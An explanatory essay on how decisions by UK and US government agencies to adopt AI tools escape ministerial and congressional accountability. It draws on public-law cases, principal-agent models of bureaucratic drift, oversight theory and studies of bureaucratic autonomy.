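# How AI adoption decisions in government agencies escape political accountability

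## Who answers for a government agency's decisions

Government agencies in many countries now use artificial intelligence (AI). The *Good practice guide for organisations using AI* (2026), from Britain's public spending auditor, the National Audit Office, gives examples such as passport gates that recognise faces, software that picks out suspicious benefit claims and programs that sort incoming letters. People have to decide whether to buy each system, how to set it up and when to let staff start relying on it. Often these people are unelected officials whom voters cannot remove. Their decisions can take effect without any elected politician knowing of them, which strains the basic democratic expectation that politicians answer to voters for what the state does.

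### The chain from voters to officials

Voters elect a legislature. The legislature passes laws and grants money, a minister takes charge of carrying out the laws, and the minister hands most of the work to permanent officials. Political scientists describe each link in this chain as a relation between a principal, who delegates a task, and an agent, who carries it out. A minister is an agent of the legislature and a principal to the department. Agents explain their decisions to their principals, up the chain to people who must face an election.

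Much of the case for letting unelected people wield public power rests on their being accountable to elected representatives. Following the sociologist Max Weber, Schmitz and Bryson (2025) argue in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* that a bureaucracy in a democracy is legitimate when its lines of responsibility trace back to those representatives. They worry about "ethics sinks", where no human being clearly holds responsibility. In their view, people create these sinks through choices about the technology and the organisation that uses it, and AI does not inherently create them. If they are right, accountability depends a good deal on who makes those choices.

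### The British version

In a parliamentary system, ministers usually sit in the legislature, and the government needs the legislature's support to stay in office. Britain adds a convention, individual ministerial responsibility, under which each minister answers to Parliament for a whole department, though no statute requires it. Under the UK Government's *Ministerial Code* (2025), the duty covers the "policies, decisions and actions" of departments and agencies, which is broad enough to include any software they run. According to *Ministerial accountability*, an explainer from the Institute for Government think tank, ministers explain what happened, put it right or apologise and, if something has gone badly wrong, may have to resign.

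Ministers answer for many decisions they do not make themselves. The legal basis for this is the Carltona principle, named after a 1943 case. Officials had requisitioned a factory, and its owners argued that the commissioners named in the regulations should have made the decision in person. The Court of Appeal disagreed. Lord Greene reasoned that ministers had too many functions to attend to them all personally, so Parliament must have expected responsible officials to act under the minister's authority. Landmark Chambers' *The Gerry Adams judgment*, a commentary by barristers, quotes a later ruling that the official's act is, in law, the minister's act, and that the minister need not authorise it beforehand or ratify it afterwards.

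The principle has limits, as the UK Supreme Court held in *R v Adams (Northern Ireland)* (2020). In 1973 a junior minister signed the order that detained Gerry Adams, the Irish republican politician, without trial. The law allowed detention only where it "appears to the Secretary of State" that a person was involved in terrorism, and there was no evidence that the Secretary of State had considered the case personally. The court held that he had to, and it quashed Adams's convictions for trying to escape. Lord Kerr's provisional view was that courts deciding whether a minister must act in person should consider the framework of the legislation, its wording and the gravity of the consequences.

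A senior civil servant, as well as the minister, answers to Parliament for a department's spending. Each department has an accounting officer, usually its permanent secretary, the most senior civil servant there. According to the UK Government's *Public spending* (2021), this official is personally responsible for the propriety, regularity, value for money and feasibility of what the department spends, and explains it to the Public Accounts Committee of the House of Commons. An accounting officer who thinks a minister's proposal fails those tests can ask the minister for a written direction to proceed. The department normally publishes the direction, which shows that the minister is responsible for the decision.

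The Public Accounts Committee asked about AI at a hearing in January 2025, transcribed in *Use of AI in Government* (2025). One member asked whether AI tools had access to the health details in letters from benefit claimants. The witness, Sarah Munby, ran the department with central responsibility for AI in government. She replied that she could not answer in detail for every use across government, and that the head of the benefits department was the right person to ask. Her reply was correct under the rules, which make each accounting officer answerable for one organisation, but it left the member without an answer.

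### The American version

The United States has the same links, arranged differently. Voters elect the President and Congress separately. The President appoints department heads with the Senate's consent and can dismiss them, and they may not sit in Congress. Congress creates agencies by statute, funds them and questions their heads in committee, but it can remove those heads only by impeachment, not by a vote of no confidence. Agency heads delegate their powers to subordinates, often in writing.

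The Office of Management and Budget, part of the President's executive office, sits between the President and the agencies. Its staff prepare the President's budget and issue instructions on how agencies manage themselves, including how they buy and use AI. An American agency answers to both the President and Congress, which may want opposite things. Britain has one obvious person to summon when a system goes wrong. The closest American equivalent is the agency head, a political appointee who testifies to Congress and serves the President.

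### What answering amounts to

Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, gave "accountability" a definition that has become standard and is narrower than the common use of the word to mean little more than good behaviour. He defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum in which the actor must explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A published register of AI systems would not be enough by this definition, because someone must also be able to question the people responsible for those systems and act on their answers.

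British ministers clearly meet the first part of the definition, but it is less certain that they face consequences. The Institute for Government notes that a Commons vote of censure against a minister has no formal effect, and that the prime minister judges any breach of the ministerial code. In 1954 the agriculture minister, Thomas Dugdale, resigned over his officials' unfair treatment of a landowner in the Crichel Down affair, although he had not known about it. In 2020, after schools had closed in the pandemic, Ofqual, England's exams regulator, used an algorithm to adjust the A-level grades that teachers had submitted. After the uproar, Ofqual's chief executive and the education department's permanent secretary both resigned under government pressure, but the education secretary, Gavin Williamson, stayed. Parliament had still not received a clear account of who was responsible.

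### Four conditions of political ownership

So a minister can have a formal duty to answer for a decision they had no part in. Political ownership is a fuller test. It requires that an elected or politically appointed office-holder knew of the decision, approved it, can reverse it and must answer for it.

In an ordinary case, a British department renews its software for email, documents and video calls. Commercial staff place the order at a discount negotiated by central buyers, and the cost falls within the sum that the Treasury lets the department spend without asking. The minister does not know about the renewal and has approved it only indirectly. Under HM Treasury's *Managing Public Money* (2025), ministers choose which areas of business to delegate to officials and on what conditions, and this area was delegated. The minister can reverse the renewal, since ministers have wide powers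 to instruct their departments, but doing so would break a contract and irritate thousands of staff. The minister must also answer for it. The renewal therefore meets two of the four conditions, that the minister can reverse it and must answer for it, and has general permission in place of specific approval. Hardly anyone would call it a democratic failure.

Suppose that the supplier adds an AI assistant to the same package. The main office suites already include one by default, according to the National Audit Office, and other mainstream products run AI in the background, where users do not always notice it. (British departments ran formal trials of Microsoft's assistant, Copilot, before rolling it out, so somebody did decide in that case.) Caseworkers in the imagined department begin to use the assistant to summarise the medical evidence in disability claims. Nobody has signed a new contract,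 and the four conditions give the same result as before. But the minister now has to answer for how the department reads sick people's evidence, under a general permission that was given for word processors.

### Kinds of automated system

How well anyone can explain a decision depends partly on the kind of system behind it. Rule-based automation, such as a computerised decision tree, follows steps that people wrote in advance, so an official can point to the rule that produced a result. Machine learning derives its own patterns from past data. Sales (2025), a UK Supreme Court justice, stressed in *AI and Public Law*, a lecture to government lawyers, that even the programmers may not foresee its answers. Language models, such as those behind Copilot and ChatGPT, are machine-learning systems trained on huge amounts of text. They write and summarise on request. An AI agent carries out a task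 in several steps and acts through other software, for example by opening a case file, checking it against a second database and sending the claimant a letter.

Carltona fits these systems awkwardly. Lord Greene's reasoning was about responsible officials, whom a minister can instruct and Parliament can ask about. Sales warned against assuming that a power which extends to a minister's officials also extends to an automated system. He saw little difficulty where AI helps a person who is actively deciding. Where no person takes part in the individual case, the agency must first ask whether it has the legal power to decide that way.

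Casale (2021), in *Around the Black Box*, goes further and proposes that courts treat reliance on a machine-learning tool as delegation of the decision. Judges would then ask how serious the decision is, how capable the tool is and how much accountability the official keeps. This would let a court rule without understanding how the model works internally. The proposal would also cover some cases where an official approves the result, because people tend to defer to computers, and an official who approves every result may not in practice be making the decisions. The lecture and the law review article do not bind any court, but they cast doubt on whether the minister's legal authority extends as far as the minister's duty to answer for the agency's decisions.

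### Five steps in an adoption decision

A department's decision to use AI is usually several decisions, often made by different people in different years. They can be divided into five steps: starting the project, choosing the product, configuring it, putting it into use and extending it. Configuration means the settings of a deployed system that determine how it treats people.

Suppose a minister announces a drive to catch benefit fraud with machine learning. Commercial staff pick a supplier, and analysts set the risk score above which the department holds back a payment and investigates. An operations director runs a trial in two offices, then leaves the system on and extends it to the others. The National Audit Office warns about this kind of drift from pilot to live use. Two years later, a different director applies the system to a second benefit.

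| Step | Who decides | Minister knew | Minister approved | Minister can reverse | Minister must answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting | Minister | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Choosing the product | Commercial staff | No | By general delegation | Yes, at the cost of the contract | Yes |
| Configuring | Analysts | No | No | Yes, once told | Yes |
| Putting into use | Operations director | Afterwards | No | Yes, with disruption | Yes |
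| Extending | Another director | No | No | Yes, once told | Yes |

The last column is the same in every row, so the duty to answer is a poor guide to who is in charge. The third row matters most to a claimant, because the score decides whose payments stop. If a new minister inherits the system and orders the analysts to raise the score after a week of bad press, the minister owns the configuration but none of the steps before it.

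Real ministers may take responsibility for more than this hypothetical one does. Officials at the 2025 hearing said a new group of ministers now sets priorities for digital projects and AI, after a period in which much of this work had grown from the bottom up. Munby added that central spending checks now single out high-risk AI, especially when it is close to decision-making. But those checks apply when a department asks to spend new money, and changing a risk score may not require any.

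### Which decisions need a minister

Ministers cannot approve every purchase, and they should not try. Lord Greene's point about volume applies to software as it did to factories. A minister who picked suppliers personally would also invite suspicion of favouritism, and would probably choose worse. Schmitz and Bryson add that officials with some independence of judgement give a state stability and planning that outlast an election. The British government is delegating more spending decisions. HM Treasury's *Reforms to the spending control and accountability framework* (2026), a letter to accounting officers, announced that most departments could spend larger sums without seeking approval, in return for more openness towards Parliament and the Treasury.

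It is an open question which decisions should go back up the chain. For spending, HM Treasury's *Novel, Contentious or Repercussive Spending* (2026) places decisions at "the lowest appropriate level" but requires departments to get specific consent for anything novel, contentious or likely to have repercussions elsewhere in the public sector, however small the amount. A first attempt to score claimants for fraud might well need this consent. But the accounting officer, who is an official, judges whether it does, and the test covers only spending.

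Case law is a better starting point. Lord Kerr counted the gravity of the consequences among the reasons for requiring a minister to decide personally. An earlier judge, whom he quoted, thought seriousness irrelevant in law but accepted that ministers decide some matters themselves out of political necessity. On either view, the effect on people is what counts, and contract size is a poor guide to it. Officials can safely decide on the office software in the example above, even though it may cost many times more than the fraud tool. The score that stops a payment deserves the minister's attention much more, but it is the decision least likely to reach the minister.

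## Why elected politicians lose control of delegated decisions

A minister may not know about a fraud score even when everyone involved acts in good faith. Since the 1980s, economists and political scientists have studied how people who delegate a task lose control of it. Most of them were writing about the United States Congress or large companies, before benefits offices bought AI, so their models need some adjustment here. But the models explain why ministers, who nearly always have the formal power to reverse a decision, so often don't use it.

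### Bureaucratic drift

Bureaucratic drift is the gap between the policy elected politicians agree on and the slightly different one an agency carries out. In *Administrative Procedures as Instruments of Political Control* (1987), McCubbins and two colleagues attributed drift to limited resources. Politicians cannot watch everything, so officials may depart from what the politicians wanted. In *Structure and Process, Politics and Policy* (1989), McCubbins, Noll and Weingast argued that closer monitoring may not be enough, because politicians may be unable to undo a departure even if they see it at once.

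A law is a bargain among people who want different things. In the United States, the House, the Senate and the President can each block a bill, so a new law settles somewhere between their preferred policies. If the agency then carries out a different policy, that policy becomes the starting point for any new vote, and one of the three may like it better than the original bargain. As long as the agency stays within the range of their preferred policies, any correction would make at least one of them worse off, and that one will block it.

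In a hypothetical example, the automation of benefit decisions is measured on a scale from 0, where caseworkers decide everything, to 10, where software does. The minister wants 3, the legislature wants 5, and they agree on 4. The agency is short of staff and wants 8. Each party's loss is the distance between the actual policy and the one it wants, and restoring 4 requires the consent of both the minister and the legislature.

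If the agency moves to 6, the minister goes from being 1 away from his or her ideal to 3 away, and wants to restore 4. The legislature is still 1 away from its ideal, though on the other side, so its members gain nothing by acting. The agency can therefore choose 6 openly and keep it. If it went beyond 6, both the minister and the legislature would gain from restoring 4.

Politicians also have limited time. If neither of them will act unless they gain more than 1, the safe limit moves out to 7, where the legislature would gain exactly 1 by going back.

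So far nobody has hidden anything. Let the politicians notice a choice of 8 with probability *p* and then reset the policy to 4. If they miss it, the agency has exactly what it wants. If they catch it, the agency is 4 away. Its expected loss is 4*p*, compared with a certain loss of 2 at the safe choice of 6, so it prefers to try for 8 whenever *p* is below one half. The threshold changes with the politicians' powers and patience:

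| Who must agree to restore 4 | Gain needed before they act | Furthest safe choice | Agency prefers a hidden 8 when *p* is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minister and legislature | Any gain | 6 | 1/2 |
| Minister and legislature | More than 1 | 7 | 1/4 |
| Minister alone | More than 1 | 5 | 3/4 |

The last row is closer to Britain. *The Political Economy of Law*, a later survey by McNollgast (the three scholars' joint pen name), places the United States at one end of a spectrum, with many points at which a law can be blocked, and the United Kingdom at the other. A British minister who can restore the agreed policy alone leaves the agency less room to depart from it openly. But that agency has much more to gain from hiding its drift than one that can openly take most of what it wants. If the example is a fair guide, control in a British department depends heavily on whether the minister finds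 out about the drift.

McCubbins and colleagues stress that politicians usually cannot restore the original agreement at 4, because they have to bargain again from wherever the agency has moved the policy. If the agency has moved it to 6, the legislature would accept only a policy above 4, so the new bargain would fall between 4 and 5, leaving the agency better off than if it had complied.

McCubbins and colleagues draw their main historical evidence from American air pollution law. Congress amended the Clean Air Act in 1970, and the courts then read the law as requiring regulators to prevent significant deterioration of the air. McCubbins and colleagues conclude that politicians could not restore the 1970 bargain because they were no longer united in supporting it. In 1977 Congress instead rewrote the procedures that the Environmental Protection Agency must follow when it makes rules. This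 is a single case, chosen to illustrate their theory, and judges rather than regulators caused the departure from the bargain. Still, it fits the claim that reversal is harder than it looks.

Brian Feinstein's *Congress in the Administrative State* provides broader evidence, drawing on more than 14,000 agency "infractions", meaning actions that a congressional committee could have held hearings about. Committees were most likely to hold hearings when the preferences of Congress, the committee and the agency made a threat of new legislation credible. This roughly matches the drift model's prediction that politicians tend not to question an agency that is safe from correction.

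The model has two weaknesses that matter for AI. In its simplest form, the agency moves once and the politicians respond once, but real officials return to the same politicians for money every year, and these repeated dealings complicate the result. The model also assumes that the agency pursues a goal of its own. *Regulatory Quality under Imperfect Oversight* (Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson, 2007) separates this kind of drift from bureaucratic slack, where officials put in too little effort. If a benefits office keeps the supplier's default risk score because nobody had time to test another, that is slack. Overruling the office would achieve little, but giving it two more analysts might help a lot.

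Software can also change policy without anyone in the agency choosing to. A supplier's update might make a tool flag many more claimants, moving the policy from 4 to 6 on the scale while officials still believed it was at 4. As before, the legislature would have no reason to restore 4. But there would be no disobedient official to discipline, and the people best placed to report the change would not know about it.

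### Control by procedure

Politicians who cannot rely on correcting an agency afterwards can try to constrain it beforehand. According to McCubbins and colleagues, the best way is to write into the law exactly what the agency must achieve and how. Legislators have to know both in advance, which they cannot do when the right policy depends on technical knowledge that keeps changing, as it did with air quality and does with AI. They can still shape the procedures the agency uses to decide.

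Procedure settles whose information counts, and McCubbins and colleagues give the burden of proof as an example. American drug companies had to prove a product safe before selling it, but the government could not stop a chemical product until somebody proved it dangerous. The two rules gave companies and their critics very different amounts of influence. The same choice arises with a tool that scores benefit claimants. Either the office has to prove the tool accurate and fair before using it, or claimants have to prove afterwards that it was not.

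Procedure also causes delay, which on this account politicians want. In formal rulemaking, a slow procedure that some American laws require, an agency must announce that it is considering a change, invite comments, hold a hearing with witnesses and cross-examination, and publish evidence for its conclusion. These steps give politicians time to step in while the old policy is still in force. Without them, the agency can change the policy before politicians can step in, and by the time they respond, a new group of people will want to keep the change. With software that group forms quickly, and it includes the staff who have stopped doing the work by hand.

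McCubbins and colleagues say that politicians design agency procedures to "stack the deck" for the groups a law was meant to favour. If this works, the agency's policy follows those groups as their wishes change, without a new law. On this view, drift is a problem only when it harms the people the politicians meant to protect. This is a serious argument for letting officials adopt AI on their own. If claimants' representatives had a real say over which tools a benefits agency used, the minister would not need to review each one.

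Administrative procedures may not favour the groups that politicians intend them to favour. In *Administrative Procedures and Political Control of the Bureaucracy*, Steven Balla studied a reform of the fees that Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people, pays to doctors. The agency had to publish its proposal and take comments, and it was more responsive to doctors who expected to lose money than to those the reform was supposed to benefit. Balla adds that Congress may have influenced the agency in other ways, so the result is evidence only against the comment procedure as a means of political control.

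Wiseman and Wright (2018) argue that administrative procedures are no longer enough for Congress to control the bureaucracy. They blame two Supreme Court decisions. *State Farm* (1983) required courts to examine closely whether an agency had justified its decision, and *Chevron* (1984) required them to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in 2024, so part of their argument is out of date.

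AI raises a more basic difficulty because most of these procedures apply to rules, not purchases. American law exempts matters relating to contracts from the general duty to publish a proposed rule and invite comments. An agency that buys a scoring tool follows procurement law instead, which legislators wrote largely to give competing suppliers a fair chance and taxpayers a fair price. In McCubbins and colleagues' terms, the deck is stacked in favour of bidders. A company that lost the tender can challenge the award, but the people whom the tool will score have no part in the process. The agency can thus present politicians with a fait accompli without breaking any rule, and often without meaning to.

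### How much discretion to give, and to whom

The political scientists John Huber and Charles Shipan argue in *Deliberate Discretion?* (2002) that legislators write long, specific statutes when they have the time and expertise to do so and distrust the officials who will carry them out. Otherwise, they leave more to officials. Hall and Miler (2008) similarly describe legislators as using detail selectively, to limit discretion when they doubt that officials will be faithful to their wishes later.

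Legislators may leave a law vague because they trust the agency to decide, and an official who uses that discretion is not escaping their control. This partly justifies many AI purchases. But legislators who deliberately gave officials discretion in a benefits statute twenty years ago are very unlikely to have foreseen that officials would use it to rank claimants by machine learning.

Writing more detailed laws also has limits as a remedy. A legislature can require an official to look at each case before a payment stops, but it can hardly set the risk score above which payments stop, because the right number depends on a model that the supplier may replace next year. It might do better to set a limit on results, such as the share of honest claimants whom the agency may investigate by mistake, and let analysts choose the score.

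The ally principle holds that principals delegate more to agents who share their aims. According to the American research summarised by Postell (2023), Congress delegates broadly, and to officials who answer to the President, when one party controls both Congress and the presidency. When different parties control them, Congress delegates narrowly and prefers officials whom the President cannot easily direct.

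The evidence for the ally principle is mixed, according to Jo (2010), in *The Ally Principle and Bureaucratic Structure*. One study of important acts of Congress since the Second World War found less delegation under divided government, but a study of how American states ran a family welfare programme from 1935 to 1996 found no such link. Huber and Shipan compared state laws on Medicaid, the health programme for poorer people, and interpreted their results as support for the principle, but Jo thinks they reported too few statistics to settle the question.

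Jo mainly objects that most of these models treat an agency as one person with one set of wishes. In Jo's model, an agency has a boss and a subordinate. The subordinate makes the first choice, and changing it takes the boss time and effort. If the two want similar things, the boss leaves the choice alone and the subordinate gets their preferred option. If they want very different things, the subordinate picks the option closest to their own preference that the boss won't step in to change.

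Suppose an agency's career staff want a policy of 8 on the automation scale. Their boss is a political appointee, and overruling them takes enough effort that the appointee does it only when their policy is more than 2 points from the one the appointee wants. If a legislature that wants 4 appoints someone who also wants 4, the staff can choose 6 without being overruled. An appointee who wants 2 would accept nothing above 4, so the legislature does better by appointing someone more extreme than itself. If overruling the staff takes so much effort that appointees accept a gap of 5 points, anyone who wants a policy between 3 and 10 will leave it at 8, and elections can change who runs the agency many times without affecting the policy.

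Suppose an agency's staff want full automation, its head wants none, and partial automation lies between them. If the choice is between full and partial automation, the agency ends up with full. If the choice is between partial and none, it ends up with partial. In both cases the difference is too small for the head to intervene. But if the choice is between full and none, the head does intervene, and the agency ends up with none. The agency therefore has no consistent preference about automation, and a minister who appoints a like-minded permanent secretary will not necessarily get a department that shares the minister's views.

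The ally principle has a narrower problem when applied to technology. A minister who is enthusiastic about AI may well give a free hand to a digital team that shares that enthusiasm. The minister and the team may agree entirely about modernising the department without ever having discussed whether to investigate young single parents more often than other claimants.

### Formal and real authority

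Politicians can lose control of decisions simply because they are busy, even when they agree with officials. The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole (1997) made this argument about firms and other organisations in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*. They distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision, and remark in passing that a country's president really controls only a few of the executive branch's decisions.

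In their model, a principal and an agent choose one project, or none, from several that look identical at the start. Each can put effort into finding out what the projects are worth, and learns either everything or nothing. The probability of learning everything is *E* for the principal and *e* for the agent. At least one project is bad enough that someone who knows nothing would rather choose none than guess.

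If the principal is informed, she picks her favourite option. If neither she nor the agent is informed, nothing happens. If only the agent is informed, he proposes his own favourite. She cannot tell whether it is best for her, but she approves it because she expects to gain something from it and might do worse by choosing blindly. He then has real authority, although she keeps all the formal authority.

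Suppose a minister is informed about 5% of a department's AI decisions and officials are informed about 90%. The minister settles 5%. Officials settle 90% of the remaining 95%, or 85.5%, and in the last 9.5% nobody knows enough to go ahead. On paper, the minister approved all of them. Of the four conditions of political ownership, this model most weakens "approved", because a signature from a minister who could not have judged the proposal adds very little.

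A minister who gives more attention to delegated decisions can end up worse off because, as Aghion and Tirole argue, officials who expect to be overruled more often have less reason to investigate. Suppose the minister is informed about 5% of decisions and officials about 90%, and an official's preferred project is worth, on average, half as much to the minister as the minister's own best choice. The minister then gets 0.05 + (0.95 × 0.90 × 0.5), or about 48% of the greatest possible benefit, before counting the effort of becoming informed. If the minister becomes informed about 10% of decisions and officials do not change their behaviour, this rises to about 51%. But if officials investigate less and are informed about only 80% of decisions, it falls to 46%.

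Ministers also have less reason to check on officials they trust. When officials' choices are worth half as much to the minister as the minister's own, each extra percentage point in the minister's chance of being informed brings 0.55 of a point of benefit. When their choices are worth nine tenths as much, it brings only 0.19. So a sensible minister checks least on the officials who seem most like-minded, and will be slowest to notice if their views diverge.

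The minister also cannot count on officials to share what they know. Aghion and Tirole ask when a subordinate would volunteer information that helps a superior investigate. The subordinate gains if the informed superior would choose something that suits him well, but loses the chance of having his own proposal approved unread. If officials are informed about 90% of decisions, they would want to help only if the minister's favourite project gave them more than 90% of the benefit their own would. Officials who fear being overruled on an AI system therefore have a reason to keep the briefing short. In practice, civil servants have professional duties to keep ministers informed, partly to counter this incentive, and many take those duties seriously.

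Several ordinary features of government shift real authority further towards officials. A superior with many subordinates learns less about each one. Aghion and Tirole find that some overload can even be useful, because it reassures subordinates that their work will not be wasted, whereas they would not believe a superior who simply promised to stay out of the way. Urgency also makes superiors more likely to approve a proposal with little or no checking, so a minister will probably approve a purchase if an official says the discount expires on Friday.

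Several superiors may control an agency more tightly, because they can veto more of its decisions, or less tightly, because the agency can play them off against each other. Clinton and co-authors (2014) count 108 committees and subcommittees that oversee the US Department of Homeland Security, although the commission on the September 11 attacks had recommended one in each chamber of Congress. Many people believe that having so many overseers has weakened Congress's control of the department.

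Aghion and Tirole also describe an arrangement much like a government pilot scheme. The agent starts a project without asking, and the principal can stop it later at some loss to herself. She will do so only if she discovers that continuing would harm her more than stopping. An inexpensive pilot is easy for a minister to stop on its first day, but each month of use makes stopping harder, until the minister will tolerate a system that he or she would have refused at the start.

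Their work suggests one protection that does not require the minister to become an expert. In a variant of the model, some projects harm the principal, and the agent can prove which ones. An uninformed principal can then refuse to approve any project until the agent proves it is not one of them. A minister could likewise refuse any scoring tool submitted without test results for its error rates. This works only if the minister's staff can check the results.

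The model takes the degree of agreement between principal and agent as given. Aghion and Tirole acknowledge that recruitment, training and careers could change it. In his work on bureaucratic autonomy, the political scientist Daniel Carpenter went further and argued that agencies with strong reputations change what politicians are willing to ask for.

For AI, the more doubtful assumption is that officials understand what they are proposing. If a supplier provides the tool, there is another link in the chain. Suppose the minister is still informed about 5% of decisions, but officials are informed about only 30% and the supplier about 90%. The minister settles 5%, officials now settle 28.5%, and the supplier settles about 60%. These figures are invented, and a department with good engineers would do much better. They illustrate how officials, like ministers, can lose real authority by approving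 what they cannot judge.

In Aghion and Tirole's model, nothing happens when nobody is informed about the options. But much software comes with features already switched on, like the AI assistants that office suites now include, and these run even if nobody in the department has looked into them.

### Police patrols and fire alarms

In both models, a lot depends on whether politicians find out. The drift example represents this with a single number, *p*. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) gave the best-known account of what determines it. Critics had complained that Congress neglected its duty to supervise agencies. McCubbins and Schwartz replied that the critics were looking for only one kind of supervision.

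In police-patrol oversight, legislators or their staff look for problems themselves, usually by reading documents, commissioning studies, visiting agencies and holding hearings (MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes, 2020). This is thorough but costly, and much of the effort goes into checking things that turn out to be fine. In fire-alarm oversight, legislators give citizens and interest groups the means to watch the agency and complain, and respond when somebody does. Other people then bear most of the cost, and legislators spend their time on problems that voters care about. A Congress that relied on fire alarms might therefore still control agencies, even though it would look idle.

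Congress may oversee the executive more actively than scholars had assumed. Selin (2023), in *Keeping tabs on the executive*, found far more oversight after counting a wider range of activities, including ones that serve as symbols and signals. But more oversight does not necessarily mean that legislators learn more. Lupia and McCubbins (1994), in *Learning from Oversight*, write that some scholars assume expert officials will mislead legislators, so that delegating means giving up control, while others assume there is enough oversight to prevent this. Neither assumption is safe, because an alarm about an agency works only if somebody raises it and legislators believe it and act on it.

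Legislators may not know whether to believe people who raise alarms, because those people have interests of their own. Bawn (1994), in *Bureaucratic Accountability for Regulatory Decisions*, argues that legislators have grounds to trust them if complaining took money or effort, if they would suffer for lying, or if they are known to want what the legislators want. Established lobbies tend to meet these conditions because they have experts and a reputation to protect. A scattered group must first work to understand what the agency proposes. With a benefits tool, the supplier and the department are organised, while claimants are scattered.

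Legislators do not automatically act on an alarm either. Hall and Miler observed that scholars had learned a lot about how laws create alarms, but much less about why individual legislators decide to intervene after one goes off.

AI has its greatest effect on an earlier step, finding out what current policy does. Bawn points out that legislators usually know what the lobbies want but are less sure what current policy does. In her example, Congress knows where the Sierra Club, an environmental group, and the coal industry stand on clean air, but not precisely what the existing standards achieve. With AI, legislators may not even know that a policy exists, and the people it affects may not know either. Someone who lives beside a factory can smell the smoke, but a claimant whose payment is late can't tell whether a caseworker was slow, a form went missing or a risk score was too high. The claimant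 may therefore complain about the delay but not about its cause.

Even if an agency announces an AI tool, individuals cannot detect some of its harms on their own. Suppose the tool wrongly flags 20 in every 1,000 honest claimants, but 40 in every 1,000 of those born abroad. No claimant could tell this from their own letter. Finding the difference requires comparing thousands of people's records, which usually only the agency and its supplier hold. Caseworkers may notice a pattern, but they would have to complain about their own employer. A company that lost the contract knows the system exists and has a motive to complain, though mainly about the tender. A year with few complaints is therefore weak evidence that an AI system is working well. Even when families did complain, in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, ministers took years to act.

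Patrols may become easier. An auditor who wants to know how 500 caseworkers treat single parents has to sample their files and guess at their reasons. If software screens claims first, the auditor can run the same 10,000 past claims through it at two different cutoff scores and count the claimants who would have lost money each time. A single cutoff also leaves individual staff less room to follow their own preferences, a long-standing worry about bureaucracy. A minister who personally set the cutoff after seeing those counts would have more control over how the department treats claimants than ministers had when caseworkers decided alone. This works only if someone tells the auditor that the system exists and the auditor can get access to it and its data, which the supplier may regard as confidential.

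## Agencies that win autonomy and ministers who avoid ownership

An auditor's findings change nothing unless a politician is willing to act on them. Some politicians want to overrule an agency but find it too popular to challenge. Others prefer not to hear about a decision they might later have to defend.

### How an agency earns deference

In *The Forging of Bureaucratic Autonomy*, Carpenter (2001) compared the US Post Office, Agriculture and Interior departments from the 1860s to the 1920s. He defines an agency as autonomous when its officials do what they want and politicians defer to them, even though the politicians would have preferred a different action or none. By this definition, an agency that does what its minister already wanted is not autonomous, even if the minister rarely supervises it.

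Carpenter finds autonomy where officials have all of the following: aims that differ from the politicians' aims, the staff and organisation to carry out their own aims, and a reputation that outside groups will vouch for. The reputation must be for something no other body can offer, and the groups must be so varied that no single party or industry can speak for them.

His opening case begins in 1903, when the Interior Department held the national forest reserves and Gifford Pinchot, the chief forester in the Department of Agriculture, wanted them. Joseph Cannon, a leading House Republican, spoke against the idea on the floor and called Pinchot's bureau a fraud, and the House sided with him. Pinchot then publicised the bureau's work until much of the press believed that nobody else understood forestry as well. He also won support from groups with little else in common, including women's clubs,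 the Sierra Club, western ranchers and the National Board of Trade. In 1905 members who had voted with Cannon two years earlier changed sides, and Congress transferred the reserves. Pinchot later charged loggers, miners and ranchers fees that Congress had never contemplated in the 1905 act. Cannon's allies complained bitterly, but Congress did almost nothing.

By the four conditions, Congress owned the transfer, because members knew about it, voted for it and could have repealed it. Congress never approved the fees. It could still have abolished them by law, but only by taking on Pinchot's whole coalition, so the reversal condition failed for political reasons. Pinchot was safe because politicians would have lost too much public support by correcting him, whereas in the drift model an agency is safe because politicians disagree with one another.

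Money and legal powers alone were not enough to win an agency autonomy. From 1902 the Interior Department had more than $100 million to spend at its own discretion on developing dry land in the West. Within a decade its Reclamation Service had wasted the money, and Congress put every project under outside review.

Carpenter thinks this kind of autonomy helped build a capable state. Officials started small experimental programmes, found allies for them and turned them into established policy by the end of the 1920s. They gave the country parcel post, postal savings banks and the beginnings of food and drug regulation. Legal Planet's *Is Bureaucratic Leadership an Oxymoron* (2012) adds that most of these ideas came from mid-level bureau chiefs, who often succeeded despite an indifferent or hostile Congress. The record is mixed, though. The Post Office used its freedom both to run the most feared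 moral police force the country had known and to refuse when President Theodore Roosevelt wanted to turn that force on his political opponents.

Samuel Kernell and Michael McDonald read this history differently. They studied rural mail delivery and concluded, according to a summary on the history site Bunk, that members of Congress chose to give up control over postal jobs because voters wanted good service more than the occasional appointment, and the old system could not supply it. If they are right, some apparent autonomy was a deal that suited the politicians. Carpenter's forest case holds up better against this objection because Cannon had publicly stated what he wanted beforehand.

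Few agencies that buy AI today would meet Carpenter's conditions. A benefits office that rents a scoring tool has no expertise that another office couldn't also rent, and any reputation for good software belongs mostly to the supplier. A tax authority with its own engineers and years of good results might come closer. Pinchot also won his fight publicly, in the newspapers, while most AI purchases escape politicians' attention because nobody has mentioned them.

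### What officials want from an AI purchase

Drift requires officials with goals to pursue, and scholars disagree about what those goals are. William Niskanen, an American economist, argued in *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* (1971) that agency heads want bigger budgets, because pay, staff and standing tend to grow with them. The agency knows what its work costs and the politicians don't, so it can offer them one large package to accept or reject.

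Suppose politicians value the first thousand fraud checks at £100,000 and each further thousand at £1,000 less than the one before, while every thousand costs £60,000. They would do best to buy 40,000 checks for £2.4 million. The agency can instead propose 80,000 for £4.8 million. The politicians value 80,000 checks at about that price, so they gain almost nothing but have no reason to refuse.

If an AI tool cuts the cost to £20,000 per thousand checks, the politicians' best choice is 80,000 checks for £1.6 million. Niskanen's agency would welcome the tool but ask for 100,000 checks and £5 million, although the work costs only £2 million. It would keep the £3 million surplus. A finance ministry that saw the supplier's invoice would not accept this request. Niskanen later concluded that officials care more about the surplus than about the total budget. Studies of American civil servants have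 found only weak links between an agency's budget and its officials' pay, which undercuts his original theory that officials seek the largest budget.

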